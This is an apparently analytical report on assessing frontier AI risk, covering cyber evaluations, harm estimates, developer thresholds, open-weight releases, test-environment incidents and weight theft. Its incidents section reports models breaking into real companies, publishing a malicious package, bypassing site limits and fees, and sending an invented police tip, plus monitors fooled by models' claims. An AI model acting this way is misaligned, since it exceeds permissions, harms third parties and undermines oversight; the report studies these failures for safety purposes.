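Neither trial can show what a determined attacker would achieve over two years, since the participants were volunteers with a deadline. NIST warns that imitating such attackers realistically may be too dangerous or unethical, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. A reassuring result also goes out of date, because a laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and the developer may have released a much better model by then.

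### Government tests of cyber ability

In cyber evaluations, the model often attacks a simulated target with no human participants. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes one such evaluation in detail. AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, alongside earlier closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

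AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest require a decade or more of experience. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. On the simulated network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. One run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A low price matters to the assessment because an attacker who fails can afford to try again.

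The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with developers, reached a compatible conclusion. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

Tests like AISI's are good at ranking models and showing how fast they improve, but much weaker at predicting real attacks. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks and can't always tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence over a long job. The tests lack the baseline needed to measure uplift, since no unskilled person attempted the same attack without AI.

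### Estimating the added harm

The results of these tests feed into a simple formula:

expected added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

In an example with invented numbers, unskilled attackers try to attack water utilities 200 times a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. If the model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, the expected added harm is 200 × 0.02 × $10 million, or $40 million a year.

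The formula assumes that the model changes only the success rate. NIST notes that models can also bring in more attackers and give them new methods. A fuller version subtracts the total harm without the model from the total harm with it. If the model also led another 100 people a year to try, the total with the model would be 300 × 0.03 × $10 million, or $90 million. The total without it would be $20 million, so the added harm would be $70 million. A trial in which the researchers recruit the participants can't measure how many more people would try because of the model.

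For attacks that happen often, the inputs can be roughly estimated, because insurers and police have records of how many attacks occur and what they cost. If each of the three inputs in the simple formula could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer would lie between $5 million and $320 million. A developer could still use this wide range to decide how much to spend on safeguards.

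Rare catastrophes are different. To take another example with invented numbers, suppose one group a year tries to cause a pandemic, and success would kill a million people. The assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the model adds nothing to the group's chance of success, a 9% chance that it adds 2 in 10,000, and a 1% chance that it adds 2 in 100.

| How much the model adds to the chance of success | Probability that this is right | Contribution to expected deaths per year |
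|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 9% | 18 |
| 2 in 100 | 1% | 200 |

The expected figure is 218 deaths a year, and 200 of them come from a possibility that the assessor gives a 1% chance. The total would rise to 418 if the assessor gave it a 2% chance, taking the extra 1% from "nothing", and would fall to 18 if the assessor dismissed it. A trial with 153 participants cannot distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance here, so the result depends mostly on a judgement that the tests barely constrain.

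The calculation is still useful because it shows which assumption most affects the answer. Two experts who disagree about a release can use it to find out whether they differ over the number of attackers, the uplift or the size of the disaster. But readers can't see these assumptions if a developer publishes only the total, or only its most likely scenario, which in this example is that the model does no harm.

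### Where developers set their thresholds

Developers mostly avoid this calculation by setting capability thresholds. A threshold describes a dangerous ability in advance, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. The developer can then act without knowing how many people will attempt an attack.

The table compares the thresholds of six large developers. Anthropic's come from its July 2026 policy. The others come from the frameworks listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a December 2025 comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

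| Developer | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training make and use known types of weapon; or replaces a rare specialist in developing new ones | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI | High: enables novices to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the work without a human | Not a tracked category | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems |
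| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Same threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta | Spreads known weapons to less skilled groups, or helps skilled groups with high-impact or new ones | Not covered | Breaks into a well-protected company network automatically, or exploits critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them |
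| Microsoft | Four levels; "high" includes meaningful help to someone with a science education in making a known weapon | Same levels | Four levels |
| Amazon | Expert-level guidance that lets a non-specialist produce and deploy a weapon | Same threshold | Lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to the formula because it refers to expected harm, but it is also the hardest to test because someone still has to estimate the attempts and the damage. Most other frameworks describe what a particular person could do with the model, which a trial can at least approximate. But words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave developers a lot of room for interpretation, and outside raters have lowered the frameworks' scores for not defining how much risk is acceptable.

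Developers disagree most about nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon put them under the same threshold as biological weapons, although the hardest step for an attacker is different. Anthropic did too until it rewrote its policy in 2026. One argument for leaving nuclear weapons out is that the material is hard to get. That argument is weaker for a state that has the material but lacks engineers. A private company would struggle to test that scenario, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

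The empty cyber cell for Anthropic is surprising because the company limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over the model's hacking ability. Anthropic also says it handles legal definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance documents. But its main safety policy sets no level of cyber ability at which an outsider could expect stronger safeguards.

The frameworks also use different baselines, which changes the results. OpenAI compares its models in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline excludes generative AI. Amazon compares with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline rises each time someone releases a better model. A model can cross a threshold under a fixed baseline even if a rival's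 model crossed it a year earlier, but it might never cross under a baseline that keeps rising.

### The risk left after safeguards

A model that crosses a threshold for dangerous abilities may still be safe enough to release if attackers can't use those abilities. Anthropic's policy calls for an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. For known types of chemical and biological weapons, the policy relies on classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and intelligence about attackers.

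A block rate alone is weak evidence of how well such measures work. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of attempts to get round it. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of getting through at least once. If the developer bans the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 14%. In the water utility example, the ban would cut the added harm from $40 million to about $6 million, assuming blocked attackers go back to their old methods. It would achieve much less if banned attackers could open new accounts.

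The developer also has to consider how hard its testers tried. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could defeat its biological weapons classifiers. It then compared their discoveries with those of its own automated attack system. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders' combined efforts. This is a demanding comparison, but outsiders seeking a reward are still a poor substitute for a state, which could have a large team and would not be motivated by the reward.

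Once a developer publishes a model's weights, most of these measures stop working. AISI points out that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. For an open-weight release, an assessor should therefore assume the risk after safeguards is close to the risk without them.

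### Does a release add risk if open-weight models can already do it?

If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, a developer may argue that its release changes little. In the water utility example, suppose an open-weight model already gives attackers a 2.5% success rate. A new closed model that raises it to 3% adds only half a percentage point, so the added harm is $10 million instead of $40 million. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied this reasoning to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, arguing that freely available models had closed the gap.

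The argument is sound in principle, because if two products give an attacker the same help, withdrawing one does little good. Whether it applies to a particular model depends on how far open-weight models lag behind that model.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published on 16 October 2026. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the group's cyber index, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months with older models, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, so a small lag in general ability doesn't guarantee an equally small one in hacking.

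A single estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones can also obscure a larger gap at the step that matters most. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model for vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher at finding and confirming flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). If building the attack is the main obstacle for an attacker, the closed model would still give them substantial extra help.

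Defenders can do a lot in six months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its lead to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

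Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits if people believe restricted models are safer. Z.ai draws the opposite lesson, that small security teams and open-source developers need these tools as much as the large organisations on Anthropic's list. Both have a point, because a restricted release gives defenders a head start, but only the defenders the developer selects, and everyone else has to wait for them to share their fixes.

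Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the head start had prevented much. Early in October, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had changed. By the end of the month, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures had made him nervous about that claim, though he largely stands by it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

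His evidence can't settle the matter, because GLM-5.3 reached attackers after selected defenders had spent months searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. A quiet September could mean that the ability was never as dangerous as people feared, or that the defenders had used their time well. Nobody knows what would have happened if attackers and defenders had got the model on the same day in April.

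The head start only helps if the fixes reach users. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users. As Lambert notes, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. But the result means publishing a fix can help attackers before it protects users, and some of the head start is lost if software companies are slow to send out updates.

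The comparison with open-weight models causes a different problem when every developer uses it. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each raises the attackers' success rate by half a percentage point. Each company can truthfully report $10 million of added harm, but no assessment includes the $50 million they have added together. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively in this way.

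Anthropic's policy allows the company to weigh a model's risk against what rivals already offer, but restricts how it uses that comparison. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If the comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Other developers could go further with little extra work by publishing two estimates of the risk a model adds, one relative to the best open-weight model and one relative to what was available in a fixed year before such models existed. The difference would show how much lower the estimated risk is because of other companies' releases.

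The cyber estimates do not apply to biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks too, and that the model refused none of the potentially dangerous ones. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine or a working system for screening orders of genetic material can take years. Six months' warning is therefore much less useful against a biological weapon, and a developer should be slower to conclude that a rival's open release makes its own release harmless.

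## Assessing models that act outside their instructions

A model can do serious harm even when no user wants it to. If it has access to the internet, passwords or a company's internal systems, it may use that access in ways nobody authorised in order to finish an innocent task.

SB 53 and the EU Code both treat loss of control as a risk category. Loss of control ranges from a model breaking a rule once to get a job done to a developer no longer being able to stop its model. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic assessed autonomous actions that could contribute significantly to a catastrophe, and left out threats that centrally involve people deliberately causing harm. The distinction is useful because the usual defences against misuse, such as banning accounts and checking customers, don't work when no customer is malicious.

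None of the 2026 incidents came close to a catastrophe, and ordinary institutions could deal with the damage, but this was partly luck. One Claude model scanned about 9,000 real targets on the internet, looking for a way to finish its exercise, and its instructions did not exclude hospitals or power companies.

The worst incidents all happened in tests, so an assessment has to begin before release, as with the cryptography discovery. Testers run models without safeguards, set tasks that reward persistence and repeat them thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and in those six, models broke into three organisations. Internal use carries a similar risk because employees often work with models before the public does. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from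 internal use to the state.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The news led Anthropic to search its own records. It reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in a fuller assessment in September.

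All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but the test environments, built by the security firm Irregular, had an open connection that neither company knew about.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, copied passwords and user data, and deleted records. Its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed the exercise included it.

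Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to enter that company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

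After scanning 9,000 targets, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

Meta and Google had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*, write that a Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a flaw in another company's service and altered its internal systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, guessing a password in one case and using login details from public online records in the other two. Google said that Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage.

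| Model | When it acted | How the developer found out | Delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | From April | Anthropic searched its transcripts and found all three cases by 24 July | Up to about three months | 30 July |
| Early Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months | 9 September |
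| Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given in Meta's statement | Irregular told Meta | Unknown | 5 August |
| Gemini | May | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | About two months | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

The victims were no quicker to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the break-in.

After its first search missed the January case, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. An outside check matters because Anthropic was relying on its own model to find its own models' misconduct. METR has begun one under an agreement that gives it access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information.

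Anthropic paused its cyber tests and its riskier training environments. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved risky tests into more strongly isolated environments and asked outside testers to adopt a set of safety practices.

Google said less about its own changes. Its vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, told reporters that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Google said it hadn't announced the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because the test's isolation failed and the model got into three companies. The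 damage was limited because the model then stopped on its own.

### Unintended actions on government websites

Anthropic then looked at tasks other than cyber tests in which Claude was supposed to use live websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) listed four kinds of unintended action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

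In most of these cases, Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. During a company researcher's ordinary work, Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency without paying the fee.

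The police tip was different, because Claude had met no obstacle. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, reporting a sighting it had invented. The department's system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 8 October after a technical review, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

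Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. It dropped some of the tests, moved others offline and cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House responded that AI companies must notify affected parties.

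### Configuration error or disposition?

In July, Anthropic called its break-ins closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a model not behaving as its developer intends). Irregular similarly described the Meta case as a fault in the test environment, with no escape or sophisticated attack. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* also treats the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as failures of containment, which security teams have known how to prevent for decades.

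Good evidence supports this view. The same fault at the same testing firm led to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. Anthropic's prompts gave the models false information, but the company still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented its four cases.

But in September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation, which had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

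Anthropic concluded that its models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Recklessness is a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Models differed in how much of each they showed. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have stopped it.

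The replays also cast doubt on Google's view that because Gemini stopped, its behaviour was not misaligned. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it continued the attack in most of the replays. Gemini stopped in all three cases, which is more encouraging, but Google would need to run similar replays to rule out luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same test environment, so a fault in it can't explain the gap. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

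Other cases involved no configuration error. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*, the model invented online personas, sent phishing emails to software maintainers and tried to insert malicious code. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI found no real-world harm.

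The best reason for caution about test results is that they may overstate how often a model will misbehave with customers. In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, apparently because they often guessed wrongly what the test was measuring. A test can still do real harm if the model reaches the internet, as happened to the companies that the models broke into.

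The configuration error let the models reach real systems, but their dispositions explain what they did there. The disposition Anthropic found is fairly narrow, since the company saw no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has ordered a cyberattack. The October cases weaken that assessment a little, because they show a milder form of the same persistence in ordinary tasks. A developer that blames only the configuration will seal its test environments, but its customers will still deliberately connect the same models to the internet.

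### What an assessment should record

The incidents suggest that a developer should record seven things for every risky test and for any internal use in which a model acts on its own.

| Item | What to record | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Which systems, accounts and actions the model may use | Anthropic's four prompts set no limits on where to look |
| Internet access | Whether a connection exists, who checked and when | Anthropic's prompts denied a connection that existed |
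| Isolation | The results of attempts to break out before the first run, and proof that the task is solvable inside the environment | Some models looked outside when they could not reach their fictional target |
| Logging | How much of the transcripts and network traffic someone reviews, including at outside testers | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample, after the fact |
| Detection time | The dates of the action, its discovery and each notification | One break-in went unnoticed for about seven months |
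| Power to stop a run | Named people on duty, and what triggers an automatic stop | The harmful runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours |
| Notification | Contacts for affected organisations, authorities and the test partner | Philadelphia police heard ten days after Anthropic found the false tip |

Test prompts should state a model's permissions as instructions rather than as facts about its environment. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the isolation fails, whereas the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as part of the simulation.

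Developers need a target for detection time, measured in minutes, for the riskiest work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. This would be much faster than months, but the malicious PyPI package was online for only about an hour. For tests without safeguards, Anthropic's approach of blocking actions before they run is safer.

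The logs should cover actions and network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning, because a record of data leaving a supposedly sealed machine doesn't depend on the model's own account. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the incidents, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

A compute provider can supply that record. It can also block the test environment's outgoing traffic from a point outside that environment, so that a tester's configuration error would not undo the block. To do this, it has to know which machines the developer wants sealed. It also needs a contact at the developer who can stop a run at any hour, because a victim who traces an attack may find the provider's internet addresses first.

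## Assessing theft of models by states, insiders and copying

Refusal training, classifiers and account bans are no more effective at preventing misuse of a stolen model than of one whose weights the developer has published. The thief can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives this danger as a reason to protect weights in hardware.

A thief also avoids nearly all of the cost, because they pay to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens with a finished model. The thief would need to know the model's architecture (how its calculations fit together), but might be able to work it out from the weights.

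An assessor can reuse the results of tests run without safeguards, but the harm also depends on who steals the model. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model for its own operations, while a criminal group might sell or publish it.

By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

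### Routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack methods that could help someone steal weights, and found real-world examples of most of them. An intruder might enter through the network, using a software flaw or a stolen password. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a software flaw that the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. The best-resourced states also collect flaws that vendors don't yet know about.

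An insider may already have permission to use the weights. A state or criminal group can bribe an employee, threaten one, or get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders were a significant one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against major states, also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

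An attacker can also get in through suppliers, by tampering with a chip or a software library that the developer trusts. Someone with physical access to a data centre can attach a device or pick up signals that leak from the equipment. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Strong defences against one route of theft don't make up for weak defences against another. A developer may guard its main copy well and still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a test server. The assessment should therefore begin with a list of every copy and everyone who can access each one.

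That list grows when a model goes on sale. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that developers usually train models on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters but serve them from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. The weights at those sites also stay unchanged across millions of requests, which gives an attacker time to steal them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the type of attacker each should stop. Developers and governments needed a common scale because "strong security" could mean protection from an amateur hacker or from a foreign intelligence agency.

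| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's ordinary data centre security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive access |
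| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is using it |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

RAND's SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority a state gives to stealing the model. SL4 covers operations that leading states can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers their few highest-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues envision an SL5 attack as involving about 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

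Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes that better attackers will defeat more of them. RAND stressed that the measures are a rough guide, so a company can't prove that it has reached a level just by implementing them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

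### What developers promise and what reviewers find

Eleven of the twelve developer policies that METR compared in December 2025 cover the security of weights. Their promises differ a good deal.

Anthropic's policy at the time promised a high level of protection against most attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. It also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not operations that a state designs specifically for Anthropic. OpenAI listed the practices, such as access management and layered defences, that it would require for models with "High" capability. Meta promised protection for its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so a measure that costs too much could fall outside the promise.

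Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly, recommending SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research. But RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company could therefore follow DeepMind's recommendation for a model that helps people make biological weapons and still have little protection against an employee who copies the model.

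These policies set out what developers intend to do, but outsiders know much less about what they have done. In a talk titled *Security*, the lead of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, noted that labs don't publish the security level they meet. Storing weights on a laptop would fail even SL2, but the speaker said that some were still on researchers' laptops and that labs would probably phase this out.

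The *International AI Safety Report* found that security varies across the industry and may be too weak against sophisticated attackers. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The task force, which includes security staff from frontier labs, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. This implies that nobody in the industry had reached SL5 by early 2026.

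An assessment should name the strongest attacker that the current defences would probably stop, and give the evidence, such as the results of an outside team's attempt to steal the weights. A promise to use "industry best practices" is not enough, because most of the industry doesn't defend itself against states.

### Dividing the work between developer and compute provider

When a developer keeps its model weights on rented machines, neither the developer nor the cloud provider can protect the weights alone. The provider controls the building and the lowest layers of software, while the developer decides who may use the model and which programs may read the weights. A sensible division gives each security task to the company that can carry it out.

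| Area | Provider's part | Developer's part | What may fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Guards the site, checks new and repaired parts, and destroys old storage | Decides which attackers the hardware must withstand | The developer assumes that the chip's protections cover physical tampering |
| Virtualisation (software that keeps customers on shared machines apart) | Fixes flaws in the separation and tells customers about them | Updates the software it installs on top | Each leaves a shared component for the other to fix |
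| Encryption keys | Protects the key service from outsiders and its own staff | Controls which machines may receive keys, and when | The developer counts weights as safe although the provider's staff can obtain the keys |
| Staff access | Vets and supervises technicians and administrators | Vets researchers and limits who can reach the weights | Nobody checks a contractor who works for both |
| Logging | Records administrators' actions and outgoing traffic | Records each use of the weights | Neither company compares the two sets of records |

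This kind of mistake is easy to make with encryption. Encrypted weights on a disk are useless to someone who steals the disk, but the chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing aims to protect them at that point too, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current commercial chips. For instance, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on security features in a separate processor. The makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, so a developer that relies on the chip to stop a corrupt technician may be assuming protection the maker never promised.

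Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet the security standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. But the developer needs the partner's help to do this properly. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* points out that cloud providers don't fully disclose flaws that they can fix without any action by customers. A developer may never learn that such a flaw left its weights vulnerable for a month. The paper also warns that newer AI cloud companies may have less mature security teams than the largest providers, and that developers short of chips may choose them anyway.

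The developer and the cloud provider have to plan together to limit outgoing data. The provider can usually set the limit in the network equipment, but only the developer knows how much data its users legitimately need. A limit can greatly slow theft because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, and others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

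The contract between the developer and the cloud provider should settle who holds the encryption keys, how soon the provider must report a flaw or a break-in, and which company may inspect the other's logs. Each company's assessment should list the protections it expects from the other, and the other should confirm the list in writing. Checks on the provider's other customers are a separate task.

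### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs, which doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but in 2026 several US developers accused Chinese companies of using it on a huge scale without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

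| Company accused | When Anthropic disclosed it | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

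The numbers have kept growing, and the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives Anthropic's September figure as nearly 200 million exchanges. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier attributed the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to architectural changes and denied that they came from distillation. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reports that Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter.

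Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the distillers went through resellers who run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request could look like an analyst asking for help with data. The distillers also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, which is especially useful for training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

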